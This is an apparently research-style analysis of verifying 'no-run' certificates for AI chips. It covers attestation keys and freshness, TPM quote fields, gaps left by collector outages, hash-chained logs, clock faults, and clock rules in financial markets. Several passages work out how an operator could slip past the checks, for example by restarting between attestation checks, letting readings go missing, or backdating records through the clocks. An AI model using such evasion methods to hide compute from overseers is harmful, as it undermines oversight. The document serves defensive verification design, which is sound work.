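Suppose a verifier is monitoring 10,000 chips over a ninety-day window and learns on day 80 that the operator extracted the chips' keys on day 20. The reports from the first 20 days are still good, because the keys were still secret when the verifier received them. The reports from the next 60 days all passed, but the verifier now has no reason to believe any of them. The capacity ceiling for those 60 days is 5.2 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU threshold. If the verifier can't establish when the theft happened, it has to discount all reports from the earliest day the theft was possible, which may be before the window began.

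The first 20 days are protected by the verifier's own record that it had received those reports by then. The dates in the reports don't protect them, since a thief can write any date before signing. If the operator produced a signed report on day 50 that supposedly filled a gap on day 10, it would prove nothing.

The harm also depends on how many chips the theft affects. Each H100 has its own fused secret, so stealing one compromises a single chip, and 60 days of computing on that chip comes to only 5.2 × 10^21 operations. A flaw that exposes the key on every chip of the same type, or a theft from the manufacturer, is more dangerous. Birkholz and colleagues want implementers to protect the factory process that installs the keys as carefully as the device itself, because an attacker who compromises either one can forge evidence.

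Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted the root attestation secret from the first generation of AMD processors with this system, which made it possible to forge reports for those parts. Patidar and colleagues exclude the theft of Intel's or Nvidia's root signing keys from the scope of their design. A company renting out servers can probably accept that risk, but a treaty would need a rule for stolen keys.

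### Telling a new report from an old one

Birkholz and colleagues set out three common ways to establish freshness, so that an operator can't pass a check by resending last week's report.

With synchronised clocks, the chip signs the time together with its measurements. The verifier accepts the report if

*time of checking − time in the report < threshold*

where the threshold leaves room for delivery and for normal disagreement between the clocks. This depends entirely on the chip's clock. Many secure environments don't have one of their own, Birkholz and colleagues note, and the clock outside may belong to a system that the operator controls. An operator who could set the clock forward could have the chip sign tomorrow's report today.

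A nonce lets the verifier limit how old a signature can be, even if the chip has no clock. If the verifier sends a nonce at 13:12:00 and the answer arrives at 13:12:04, the signature is at most four seconds old, because nobody could have known the number earlier. The signed readings may be much older, since a chip can store an energy reading at 09:00 and sign it at 13:12. To work out a reading's age, the verifier has to rely on the chip to report how long it held the reading, then add the four seconds.

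Epoch identifiers replace the individual challenges. A central distributor broadcasts a new identifier to all the chips and the verifier at regular intervals, and each chip includes the latest one in its reports. This is convenient with many thousands of chips, but it dates reports less precisely. If the identifier changes every hour and the verifier also accepts the previous one to allow for slow networks, a report could be almost two hours old.

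Attackers can also block the broadcasts, leaving an honest chip with an old identifier so that its reports look stale. Or they can delay the broadcasts to trick the verifier into accepting an old report as new. A connection that detects missing or reordered messages deals with blocking, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that it doesn't stop delays.

During a six-hour network outage, a chip that depends on nonces or epoch identifiers receives nothing new to sign, so it can't produce evidence dated to those hours. A chip with a trustworthy clock could keep signing dated reports and deliver them afterwards. Birkholz and colleagues describe a combination in which a nonce exchange first measures how far the chip's clock is from the verifier's, and later evidence relies on timestamps. This would probably suit a no-run certificate better than any single method, but it still needs a clock that the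 operator can't alter.

### Why a valid report covers only a moment

Requiring fresh evidence doesn't prevent a device's state from changing immediately after it produces that evidence, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge. On Targon's schedule, a chip could pass a check at 12:00, restart at 12:01 with different software, and restart again with the approved software in time for the next check at 13:12.

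Suppose the two restarts take ten minutes in total, a figure invented for illustration. The operator then has 62 of every 72 minutes, or 86%, for forbidden work. Because a training run can stop and resume, the operator could do this in all 1,800 intervals of a ninety-day window. For 10,000 chips, the ceiling on one interval is only 4.3 × 10^22 operations, but the ceiling on all 1,800 is 7.8 × 10^25, the same as if there had been no checks.

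More frequent checks help because restarts then take up a larger share of the time between checks. With a check every 15 minutes, the same operator would have 5 usable minutes between checks. With checks less than 10 minutes apart, it would have none. Irregular timing should also help, since the operator wouldn't know when to have the approved software back in place. But direct evidence that no restart took place between two checks would be better.

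### Two TPM quotes, 72 minutes apart

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in many computers, can supply some of that evidence. It is built to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* specification, whose latest version dates from March 2026. As a server starts up, its software records measurements in the TPM. The TPM can then sign a summary of them, called a quote, together with the verifier's nonce.

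A quote also includes four fields about the TPM's history. Arch Linux's *tpm2_gettime(1)*, a manual page for a related command, defines them. *Clock* is how long the TPM has had power, in milliseconds. *resetCount* is the number of full resets since someone last cleared the TPM. *restartCount* is the number of lesser interruptions since the last full reset, such as the computer sleeping and waking. *Safe* is "yes" if the TPM has never reported a higher clock value than the current one.

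Suppose the verifier takes one quote at 12:00 and another at 13:12 by its own clock. The table gives three possible results for the later quote, with clock values converted to minutes.

| Field | 12:00 | 13:12, no interruption | 13:12, one reset | 13:12, two resets and a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 10,000 | 10,072 | 10,062 | 10,050 |
| resetCount | 14 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| restartCount | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
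| Safe | yes | yes | yes | no |

If there was no interruption, the clock has advanced by exactly 72 minutes and neither count has changed. The TPM had power throughout, and both quotes come from the same startup. The verifier can therefore apply the startup measurements to the whole interval, which neither quote would justify on its own.

With one reset, the TPM was without power for ten minutes, and the verifier can work out when. The command in the Arch Linux manual also returns a signed value for the time since the last startup. If that is 20 minutes, the server restarted at 12:52. It had power for 62 minutes in all, so it must have run for 42 minutes before the reset and lost power at 12:42. The two quotes cover the software before and after the break.

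The reconstruction is good evidence, but not conclusive, because restartCount returns to zero at every full reset. If the server slept and woke at 12:20, the reset has erased the evidence. A reset can also erase running totals on the chips, which is a separate problem.

Two resets mean that there was a complete session between the quotes, and the verifier has no measurements from it. The server could have run anything in that time. The clock doesn't help much either, because the safe flag is "no". The TPM code that Android publishes sets this flag to "no" when the TPM starts after a shutdown that wasn't orderly. The clock may then have resumed from an older saved value, in which case the server had power for longer than the 50 minutes calculated by subtraction.

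A genuine power cut would produce a "no", so a "no" shouldn't count against the operator by itself. The flag can also behave oddly on real machines. In a 2018 mailing-list exchange, Roberts and Oliver discussed servers whose flag changed between quotes about five minutes apart, although the machines had not restarted. The puzzle was that most of these servers' quotes had a "no", though Oliver, who had checked thousands of quotes, treated 1 ("yes") as the strange value. The exchange ended without an explanation.

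Even a perfect pair of quotes doesn't show what happened to the AI chips between them, because the fields belong to the server's TPM and the chips are separate devices. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who can change a GPU's firmware, move the GPU between virtual machines, or detach and reattach it, and the server might stay on throughout. Patidar and colleagues tie the devices together by putting the GPUs' signed report inside the processor's report at each check. This establishes which GPUs the server has at that moment, but not whether they restarted since the last check. Each GPU would need its own signed restart count to establish that.

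Attestation can also miss software that starts later. A TPM's measurement record only grows, so an intruder can't remove earlier entries, but Herrmann and colleagues concede that an attacker who controls the operating system can suppress future ones. Even an uninterrupted session is no evidence against training if the approved software can itself train a model.

### Whether rivals can rely on each other's chips

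The commercial case for attestation is good. The hardware is already in data centres, the checks are automatic, and an operator with full control of the server's ordinary software can't forge a report unless the protected hardware or firmware has a flaw. Asad and colleagues describe attestation as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one, the chipmaker. That arrangement may work very well for two companies that both trust AMD or Nvidia.

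Two rival governments may have no such company in common. If China operates Nvidia chips and the United States verifies them, the American side may trust Nvidia, but it doesn't control the building that houses the chips. Asad and colleagues say that AMD's security model relies on whoever hosts the machines not to attack the hardware, and under a treaty the host is the party that the verifier is monitoring. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not devices that others own. Researchers have recently demonstrated physical attacks on several current kinds of trusted hardware.

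The Chinese side would worry about relying on Nvidia, which holds the root key, publishes the reference hashes and decides which certificates to revoke. If the US government put pressure on the company, chips that had not been tampered with could start failing their checks. The operator might also object to the attestation reports because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, knowing that a device runs weak firmware helps an attacker target it. If the chips were Chinese-made, the Americans would instead depend on a Chinese company's signature.

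In principle, a suspicious government could inspect the chips. RFC 9334 allows a verifier to accept the keys of individual devices after doing its own security analysis, without relying on the manufacturer's general endorsement. But Gu and colleagues' experience with the H100 suggests that this would take a lot of work. Public sources disagreed about which of the GPU's internal processors performs attestation. The researchers scanned about 4.2 million register locations with the chip in its protected mode, and 1,042 still returned non-zero values. They couldn't tell what all of these were for and called on Nvidia to explain. A state laboratory would have more money and better equipment, but it would still have to show that nothing was hidden in a very complicated chip.

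This is why some verification proposals try to avoid relying on a chip that both sides must trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is one example. The network taps and power meters that Baker and colleagues propose also need protection from tampering, but they do a simpler job than an AI chip, and both sides could more plausibly examine them. Attestation still seems worth keeping alongside them, because it takes little effort, can be done often, and forces a cheat to defeat the hardware as well as falsify the paperwork.

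How much a certificate can rely on attestation depends on the parties. A national regulator could reasonably base a domestic company's certificate largely on attestation, since breaking into thousands of chips would be difficult and the company would risk prosecution. Between rival states, the other sensors would have to account for the chips' time without relying on attestation. A missed attestation would then do little damage to the certificate. In the domestic case, a single flaw that exposed every chip's key could invalidate the certificate for most of the period it covers.

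## Collector outages

Attestation gives the verifier a reason to believe a chip's readings, but the collector still has to get them from the chip to the archive. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a fairly typical arrangement on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips in 63 servers, which Lablup runs with SK Telecom and three other companies. Each server has four small programs called exporters, which publish current readings from the chips, the operating system and the job scheduler. Every 30 seconds the monitoring system fetches these readings and stores them in a database.

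Exporters of this kind normally keep no history, so if the system misses a fetch, nobody can later query the chip to find out how busy it was at that moment.

### Where readings get lost

The agent, the program on the server that gathers or sends the readings, can crash while the chips keep computing. If the network link is cut, the agent keeps running but can't send its data. A carefully designed system stores the readings in a local buffer until the link returns, but a long outage can fill the buffer. The archive can also fail even when everything else has worked.

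Microsoft lost customers' security logs after a bug stopped some of its monitoring agents from uploading properly from 2 September 2024. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, the company detected the problem on 5 September and took two more weeks to introduce a workaround. It repeatedly restarted the agents or servers, which only partly worked. The agents had kept storing data locally, but once that storage was full, new entries overwrote old ones, according to an account on CISO2CISO.

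The fault at Microsoft affected only some of the agents, but its length is worrying. It lasted more than 11.6 days, and in that time ten thousand chips with no records at all could perform up to 10^25 operations, the EU threshold.

A full buffer should be easy to avoid. Lablup's cluster produced about 126 gigabytes of raw readings in 55 days, or 4.5 megabytes per chip per day. At that rate, an eight-chip server could hold a ninety-day window in 3.3 gigabytes. The buffer needs to be on disk. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that keeps its readings temporarily in the server's main memory. That is fine for finding faults quickly, but a power cut would erase the readings.

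### Missing readings are not zeros

A chip with no readings in the archive could be in any of several states, and they have very different consequences for a certificate.

| State of the chip | What the verifier receives | Computation during that hour |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Nothing | None, if someone can prove that it was off |
| On but idle | Signed readings of zero activity | None in the time the readings cover |
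| Working, readings late | Nothing yet | Unknown until the readings arrive |
| Working, readings gone | Nothing, ever | Anything up to the capacity ceiling |

Only the idle chip has produced evidence that it was idle. The other three look identical on the day, so the verifier needs other evidence, such as readings from a power meter on the rack, to tell which one was off. Large sites may have many such chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects that handling chip failures at larger scales would take 5% to 20% spare capacity, or 500 to 2,000 extra chips for every 10,000 in use.

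Suppose the collector for 100,000 chips fails for 30 hours, and the verifier's software fills the blanks with zeros. The archive now contains 3 million chip-hours that look idle, and the software finds no run above 10^25 operations. But the chips could have performed up to 1.08 × 10^25 operations in those 30 hours, so the correct verdict is "undecided".

If a database adds up only the readings it has, the total is the same as if every missing reading were a zero, even though nobody entered one.

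Filling the gaps with estimates is more respectable, but no better for this purpose. Engineers often estimate a missing reading from similar devices' readings at the same moment. *The Tethys Dataset* (2026), a study of 45 smart water meters in which 1,109,219 of 2,525,344 hourly readings were missing, reports that this fails when the gaps coincide, because the similar devices' readings are missing too. Even when those readings exist, they are direct evidence only about the devices that produced them. If 9,999 of 10,000 chips were answering users' queries, the last one probably was too, but a certificate can't rely on that if the operator chose which chip went silent.

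A single missing chip is easy to overlook. Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, studied servers at GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, where chips sometimes "fall off the bus" (the server loses contact with them). The exporter may keep responding normally and reporting the remaining chips. In one case in June 2025, the server's half-hourly health check flagged the fault many hours after the chip readings had vanished. A chip in this state is probably broken and idle, but its readings would vanish in the same way if the operator had moved it to an unmonitored machine.

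Counting the readings can reveal gaps in the data. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) tests a dataset for completeness by sorting the readings into one-second bins and checking that every bin has the same number of rows, with one row per processor core, power socket and so on. A no-run verifier should compare each count with the inventory as well as with the previous second's count, because the count also stays constant when a chip has never reported.

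### Heartbeats, sequence numbers and hash chains

A heartbeat is a short message that a device sends on a fixed schedule, even when it has nothing else to report. If the heartbeats stop, the verifier knows at once that something is wrong. Prometheus, the monitoring software at GWDG, similarly records whether each fetch succeeded. But an exporter can keep answering after it has lost contact with a chip, so a certificate would need a heartbeat from each chip rather than one per server.

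Heartbeats don't show how many readings went missing, so each record needs a sequence number that goes up by one each time. The chip, or a trusted component beside it, must assign the numbers. If the collector numbers records as they arrive, a reading that never reached it leaves no gap in the sequence.

A hash chain adds protection against anyone rewriting the records. Each one includes a hash of the record before it:

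*record n = n + readings + hash of record n − 1 + signature*

Changing record 130 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one inside record 131.

Suppose a chip makes one record a minute, and the verifier receives records 1 to 100 and 161 to 200. If the signing key is safe and the numbering works, the chip must have stayed on and made the 60 missing records, which were lost afterwards. The gap doesn't show what the chip was computing during that hour, so the hour counts as unobserved.

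A crash of the monitoring software would leave a different trace. The chip might make record 100, then make no records for an hour before record 101. No record number would be missing, but the timestamps would show the gap if the clock is accurate. No late records could fill that gap, because none were made during that hour.

In the original example, late delivery can close the gap completely if the sender has kept copies. The verifier checks the 60 signatures, then checks the hashes backwards from record 161, which it already holds. Record 161 contains the hash of record 160, so only the original record 160 will match. Record 160 contains the hash of 159, and so on down to 101, which must contain the hash of 100. If all 60 records pass, the hour is as well documented as any other. This holds even if the operator stole the key during the delay, because record 161 reached the verifier before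 the theft.

If only some of the missing records arrive, the latest ones are more useful than the earliest. If records 121 to 160 arrive, the chain links them all to record 161, and only 20 minutes remain unaccounted for. If records 101 to 140 arrive instead, the chain back from record 161 breaks at the missing records 141 to 160. Nothing the verifier already held determines what records 101 to 140 should contain, so it has to rely on their signatures alone.

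The readings could still be false. If the operator had the key before the outage began, it could have written anything in all 60 records and chained them correctly.

### The end of the log

A chain also can't show that its last part is missing. Suppose the chip made records 201 to 260 and the operator deleted them. Records 1 to 200 would still form an unbroken chain, with no gap in the numbering and every hash in place.

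To detect records missing from the end of a log, the verifier needs to know how long the log should be. At the end of the window, it can send the chip a fresh nonce and ask for a signed reply with the chip's latest sequence number and hash. If the log stops at record 200 and the chip reports 260, then 60 records are missing, and the verifier can check them against the hash if they turn up. It is better still to include both values in every heartbeat. With a heartbeat every ten minutes, an operator can't cut off more than about ten minutes of records without the verifier noticing.

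Dead chips are a problem because the verifier can't query them. Lablup describes one that repaired 254 faulty rows of its own memory over about 55 days without reporting an error. The operators then had to replace it because the server no longer recognised it. The log of such a chip stops, and all the time after its last record counts as unobserved unless the verifier can inspect the chip or otherwise establish that it stayed out of use. This matters little for one chip, since 45 days come to 3.9 × 10^21 operations, or 0.04% of the EU threshold.

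### Single servers and shared collectors

Other evidence mostly agrees with Erben and colleagues' estimate of one hardware failure every 30 minutes at 100,000 chips. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips. Scaling that rate up to 100,000 chips also gives one every 30 minutes. This assumes that the failure rate rises in proportion to the number of chips, and *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, cites measurements that support this for jobs on more than 32 chips.

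Lablup's own cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, which scales to one every 23 minutes at 100,000 chips. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, cites an estimate of less than half an hour between failures from network links alone, even if each link lasts five years on average. Salpekar and colleagues at Meta give the highest rate, one failure every 18 minutes. But they recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on about 32,000 chips, which would scale to only one every 50 minutes at 100,000 chips if each server holds eight.

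These figures describe hardware faults or training interruptions, not lost readings. A memory error can stop a job while monitoring continues, and a monitoring agent can crash on a healthy server. In Lablup's cluster, 4 of the 17 failures involved an unreachable server or a disconnected chip. Of Meta's 678 interruptions, 119 came from host maintenance, kernel faults or reboots, which probably also stopped the monitoring software. So roughly one failure in five might leave a gap in the readings.

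Suppose each of those gaps silences an eight-chip server for a whole day, which is a guess. With a failure every 30 minutes, 100,000 chips would lose about 166,000 chip-hours of monitoring in ninety days. The chips could perform at most 6.0 × 10^23 operations in that time, or 6% of the EU threshold of 10^25. A verifier could tolerate that, but it would use up most of a 10^24 limit.

Failure of a collector that serves the whole cluster is far more dangerous than single-server failures. The ceiling for a one-day outage, 8.6 × 10^24, is about 14 times the ceiling for three months of single-server failures. The chips also stop reporting at the same time, which a hidden training run would need.

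Shared collectors do fail. For roughly 3.5 hours on 14 November 2024, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lost about 55% of the logs it would normally have sent to customers (Cloudflare, 2024). CyberInsider's *Cloudflare system outage results in loss of customer logs* explains that separate services collect, sort, buffer and deliver the logs. A faulty update left the collecting service with blank settings, which it treated as meaning that no customer had logs to deliver. TechRound reports that engineers reversed the update within five minutes, but by then the service had begun to send logs for every customer, and the volume overwhelmed the system.

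A second collector helps only if it won't fail for the same reason. Software changes triggered both the Microsoft and the Cloudflare losses, and a company with two copies of the same collector would probably update both. A network tap, which shares no software with the collector, would be a better backup.

A percentage such as Cloudflare's 55% also isn't enough without knowing how the losses were spread across chips. On 10,000 chips, losing 55% of the readings for 3.5 hours could mean that every chip lost about half of its readings at random, or that 5,500 chips lost all of theirs. In the first case, with one reading every 30 seconds, the chance of losing any particular 20 in a row, or ten minutes' worth, is about 6 in a million. The remaining readings would show what each chip was generally doing, and a running total such as energy use could cover many of the gaps. Both cases amount to 19,250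 chip-hours and a ceiling of 6.9 × 10^22 operations, but only the second gives an operator thousands of connected chips to use unseen.

A verifier might therefore discount scattered losses, but it would first have to be confident that they were random. Bidollahkhani and colleagues warn that missing chip readings often aren't random, because driver resets and hardware faults cause many of them. An operator could also choose which readings to drop.

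### Averages and the chips they hide

Erben and colleagues suggest using averages because they think logs for individual chips would be unwieldy at this scale. Averaging loses very little accuracy for a declared run. They cite an estimate that a failure every three hours reduced the efficiency of Llama 3's training by only about 1%.

Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips reports average participation of 95% over ninety days. Every chip may have missed 72 minutes a day, or 5,000 chips may have sent nothing all quarter. In the second case, the operator had an unmonitored cluster that could reach 10^25 operations in 58 days at 40% utilization. Both cases give the same average and the same ceiling on unreported computation, 3.9 × 10^25 operations.

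An average can hide a training run even when no reading is missing. If 100,000 chips normally draw 489 watts each, and a run pushes 5,000 of them up to 700 watts, the average rises by about 2%, to 500 watts. A busy week for the chatbot could raise it just as much. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures* reports that servers' built-in power readings can differ from external meters by around 5%. With readings for each chip, the 5,000 would stand out, and a detector like Rahman and Tajdari's could examine them one by one.

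The logs are also manageable in size. At Lablup's rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 41 terabytes of raw readings in ninety days. By comparison, storage use on Lablup's 504-chip cluster grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly from saved copies of the model. Software can check the readings, and the operator could store them and give a regulator samples on request.

Some aggregation is still reasonable if it adds up the gaps instead of averaging the readings. The regulator could ask for the total chip-hours without a valid record and a list of the chips and times affected.

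### Published loss rates

No operator of a large AI cluster appears to have published figures in 2025 or 2026 on how much of its monitoring data it loses. The Microsoft and Cloudflare incidents date from 2024 and involved general cloud logs, and each was a single event, which is not enough to calculate a rate of loss.

The closest figure to a loss rate comes from GWDG. Bidollahkhani and colleagues matched 69 chip-related incidents between January 2025 and February 2026, and had complete, aligned data for only 15 of them. This isn't a true loss rate, because data was most likely to be missing during incidents, and some of the other 54 archives may not have been ready. The researchers say they have still to release statistics on gaps.

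The rate at which collectors lose records matters because the permissible loss shrinks as clusters grow. Over ninety days, with no declared training to add, a cluster of 10,000 chips can lose records for up to 12.9% of its chip-time before the ceiling reaches 10^25 operations. For 100,000 chips the limit is 1.3%, and for a million it is 0.13%, or less than three hours. Operators could measure their own loss rates by counting rows in archives they already have, but none seems to have published the result.

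## Clock faults

A record can reach the archive complete and correctly signed but with the wrong time, so the verifier can't be sure which hours it covers.

Computers keep time in two ways. A wall clock gives the date and time of day, and software or an administrator can set it. A monotonic timer counts up from a starting point, usually the last startup, and never runs backwards. Records normally carry wall-clock time, since a verifier can't work out the date from a timer reading of 3,020 minutes alone.

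A clock's offset is its difference from a reference at a given moment, for instance 40 seconds fast. The reference is normally Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's common time standard. Drift is the gradual change in the offset when a clock runs slightly too fast or too slow. A step is a sudden change in the offset, such as when someone resets the clock. Loss of synchronisation means that the clock is no longer being compared with a reference, so its offset can grow unnoticed.

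Drift adds error slowly. A clock that runs 20 parts per million fast, fairly ordinary for the quartz crystals in computers, gains 1.7 seconds a day. Without correction, it would be about 2.6 minutes fast after ninety days. Errors of hours or years usually come from a step, or sudden jump, as when a dead battery resets a server's clock to its factory date.

### How computers set their clocks

Most computers use the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which uses one exchange of messages with a time server to estimate the offset. Suppose a computer sends a request when its clock reads 0 milliseconds and gets the reply at 61. The server's clock reads 130 when the request arrives and 131 when the reply leaves, so the two messages spent a total of 60 milliseconds travelling. The NTP calculation treats each journey as taking half of that, which means the request arrived when the computer's clock read 30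 and the server's read 130. The estimate is therefore that the computer's clock is 100 milliseconds slow. If the journeys were unequal, the estimate could be wrong by at most 30 milliseconds, provided the server's clock is right.

The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) is far more accurate on a local network, because the network hardware records when each timing message arrives and leaves. A master clock passes the time along a chain of devices, which correct for the delays on the way. To keep the last device within one microsecond of the master after 100 links, McCall's 2023 working paper, *Time Sync Informative Annex*, allots 800 nanoseconds of error to the devices and 200 to the links. McCall explains that algorithms can reduce errors from drift, but not errors in the timestamps themselves.

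Plain NTP replies are easy to forge. Network Time Security, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8915 in 2020, lets a computer check that a reply came from the right server and that nobody altered it on the way. An attacker can still delay messages, but causing a ten-minute clock error this way would require a round trip of at least twenty minutes, which a careful program would reject.

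This protects an honest operator from outsiders but does little to protect the verifier from the operator, who may own the time server and can usually set a machine's clock by hand.

Roughtime, a protocol that began at Google, is more useful against a dishonest operator, although it is designed to be accurate only to within seconds. The computer sends a nonce, and the server signs a reply containing that nonce and the time. The computer can then derive a new nonce from the reply and send it to a second server. If the second server's time is earlier than the first's by more than their stated uncertainties allow, the signed replies prove that at least one server was wrong.

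A no-run scheme could use the same signed replies from time servers to date records. If the chip sends the hash of its latest record as the nonce, the signed reply shows that the record existed by that time. If the chip then copies the reply into its next record, that record must have been made after the reply. With a reply every ten minutes, the verifier could place every record within about ten minutes of its true time without trusting the chip's clock. The scheme would still need time servers that the operator doesn't control.

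### Uncertain edges

A gap may be longer than it looks if the timestamp on the reading just before or just after it is wrong, so a cautious verifier adds the largest possible error at both edges:

*added time = number of gaps × 2 × largest error at an edge*

Suppose the collector for 10,000 chips fails 100 times in a ninety-day window.

| Largest error at each edge | Added time | Added to the ceiling | Share of 10^25 |
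|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 0.2 seconds | 2.0 × 10^18 | 0.00002% |
| 1 second | 3.3 minutes | 2.0 × 10^21 | 0.02% |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 hours | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6% |

A clock error of one second hardly affects the certificate, even at a limit of 10^24 operations. An error of five minutes would use up 60% of that limit. On 100,000 chips, the same error would use up 60% of the EU threshold. The effect also depends on how many chips are silent in each gap. The earlier estimate for a cluster of that size was about 860 single-server failures in a window, each silencing eight chips. With a five-minute error at each edge of every gap, those failures would add only 4.1 × 10^21 operations.

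These totals are worst-case figures. If a clock is five minutes fast throughout, an outage from 12:00 to 13:00 appears in the archive as one from 12:05 to 13:05. The gap is in the wrong place but still an hour long. Its recorded length is wrong only if the clock's offset changes between the readings at the start and end of the gap. This can easily happen when a restart causes both the outage and a step in the clock.

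The verifier can do this sum only if it knows the error can't exceed five minutes. Without such a limit, it may have to discard records that look good. Suppose a network failure cuts off 10,000 chips for ten days, after which the operator delivers 240 hours of signed, consecutively numbered records. The records cover all ten days if the clocks ran at the right speed, but if the clocks ran at double speed, the chips could have made the same records in five days and used the other five for training.

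A clock is unlikely to run at double speed by accident, but an operator with access to the circuit board might be able to replace the crystal that sets its pace. If the verifier can show that the clocks ran no more than 1% fast, at most 2.4 hours are in doubt, and the ceiling is about 8.6 × 10^22 operations. If it can't put any limit on their speed, all ten days count as unobserved even though no record is missing, and the ceiling is 8.6 × 10^24 operations, or 86% of the EU threshold.

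### Records that no longer line up

Clock errors also make it harder to compare one machine's records with another's. Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 chips ran a permitted job from 14:00 to 16:00, and the chips' readings agree, but the building's power meter shows the extra power from 14:10 to 16:10. Taken literally, these records mean that the chips used no extra power for the first ten minutes of the job and did ten minutes of undeclared work after it. In ten minutes, 10,000 chips can do only 6.0 × 10^21 operations. But if the mismatch recurs with ten jobs a day for ninety days, the apparent undeclared work could reach 5.4 × 10^24 operations.

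A constant offset is easy to correct. If moving the meter's record back by ten minutes makes every job in the window line up, the meter's clock was probably ten minutes fast. If every job needs a different correction, a constant offset can't explain the mismatch. The verifier could still compare energy totals over a whole day, where a ten-minute error matters much less, but it couldn't use the meter to check individual jobs.

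Detecting one training run spread across many chips may require the servers' clocks to agree more closely. Chips in a training run exchange results in repeated cycles, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. If each cycle lasts a few seconds and the clocks disagree by up to 40 seconds, this shared pattern may not be visible in the archive. A detector that examines each chip separately would not have this problem.

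### A ten-minute step backwards

Suppose a chip makes one record a minute, and its wall clock is correct until 12:30, when it jumps back to 12:20. The table shows some of the records.

| True time | Timestamp | Sequence number | Monotonic timer (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:20 | 12:20 | 500 | 3,020 |
| 12:29 | 12:29 | 509 | 3,029 |
| 12:30 | 12:20 | 510 | 3,030 |
| 12:39 | 12:29 | 519 | 3,039 |
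| 12:40 | 12:30 | 520 | 3,040 |

Every timestamp from 12:20 to 12:29 now appears twice. An archive that sorts by timestamp would mix the two sets of records. One that allows only one reading per chip per minute would keep only ten of the twenty readings.

The sequence numbers put the records back in order. The timer shows that records 509 and 510 were a minute apart, so the chip's monitoring did not stop. The timer would also distinguish a ten-minute forward step in the clock from a software crash, which leaves a similar gap in the timestamps. It would advance by ten minutes or more in a crash (if the chip stayed on), but by only one minute in a step.

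Neither the sequence numbers nor the timer can restore the date. The clock may have been right until the jump and ten minutes slow afterwards, as in the table, or ten minutes fast until the jump and right afterwards. The last three columns would be the same in both cases.

One reliable outside time would settle the question. If record 515 is a prompt reply to a nonce that the verifier sent at 12:35, its true time is known to within a few seconds. The verifier can then use the timer to date all the other records since the last startup, with an error of about 12 seconds a week if the timer drifts by 20 parts per million. After a restart the timer may begin again from zero, and the verifier would need another outside time.

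### New dates on old records

An operator that controls its chips' clocks can use them to hide a training run. Suppose the certification window opens on Tuesday. On Monday the operator sets the clocks forward by 24 hours and has the chips answer users' queries, so they sign a day of ordinary readings dated Tuesday. On Tuesday the operator trains a model with the collector switched off, then submits Monday's records as if a slow network had delayed them.

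The trick only moves the gap from Tuesday to Monday. If another certificate covers the previous quarter, the gap appears there. A nonce that the verifier first sent on Tuesday would also expose the trick, since records made on Monday couldn't contain it.

If the collector adds the time and the chip signs only the reading, a dishonest collector could submit Monday's readings again with Tuesday's date, and both copies would pass the signature check. The chip therefore has to sign the timestamp and sequence number along with the reading.

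### Clock rules in financial markets

Stock markets already have binding rules on clocks because regulators need to reconstruct the sequence of trades. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) notes that a venue may receive several thousand orders a second. At 5,000 orders a second, a 50-millisecond clock error could misplace an order by 250 positions.

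The EU's clock rules originally came under MiFID II, its main directive on financial markets, but legislators have since moved them to a companion regulation, MiFIR. The Commission's new technical standards (2025/1155) appeared in the EU's Official Journal in November 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025). Their clock provisions have applied since 2 March 2026.

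In the United States, brokers and exchanges report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database of orders and trades. The accuracy limits below come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), the regulation's own text, and the CAT NMS Plan's *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?*.

| Clocks | Largest permitted error |
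|---|---|
| EU venues that process a message within a millisecond, and high-frequency traders | 100 microseconds |
| Slower EU venues, and EU firms that publish or combine trade data | 1 millisecond |
| EU voice trading, negotiated trades and quotes that need a human reply | 1 second |
| US exchanges and FINRA, the body that oversees brokers | 100 microseconds |
| US brokers | 50 milliseconds |
| US clocks used only for manual orders | 1 second |

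Accuracy is different from granularity, the smallest unit that a clock records. A timestamp with seven decimal places can still be ten minutes wrong. The fastest EU trading venues must record time in units of 0.1 microseconds or smaller. ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator, has confirmed that they may send timestamps in whole microseconds, or six decimal places, to the service that combines trading data from different venues.

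FINRA's *6820. Clock Synchronization* (2017) sets out the American duties most fully. A broker's clock has a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, which must cover its difference from the national atomic clock, the delay in receiving the time, and any drift. Brokers must synchronise their clocks before the market opens each business day and check them during the day. They must log every synchronisation and its result, note each time a clock exceeds the tolerance, and keep five years of results. They also certify their compliance periodically and report violations above set thresholds.

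Two compliant brokers' clocks can still differ by 100 milliseconds. Soon after regulators approved the CAT plan, WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* reported doubts that the data would be accurate, given the drift between exchanges' and brokers' clocks.

European trading venues and their members must be able to show how they trace their time to UTC. They must document the system, identify the exact point at which it applies a timestamp, and review its compliance at least once a year. The clock articles set no period for keeping logs.

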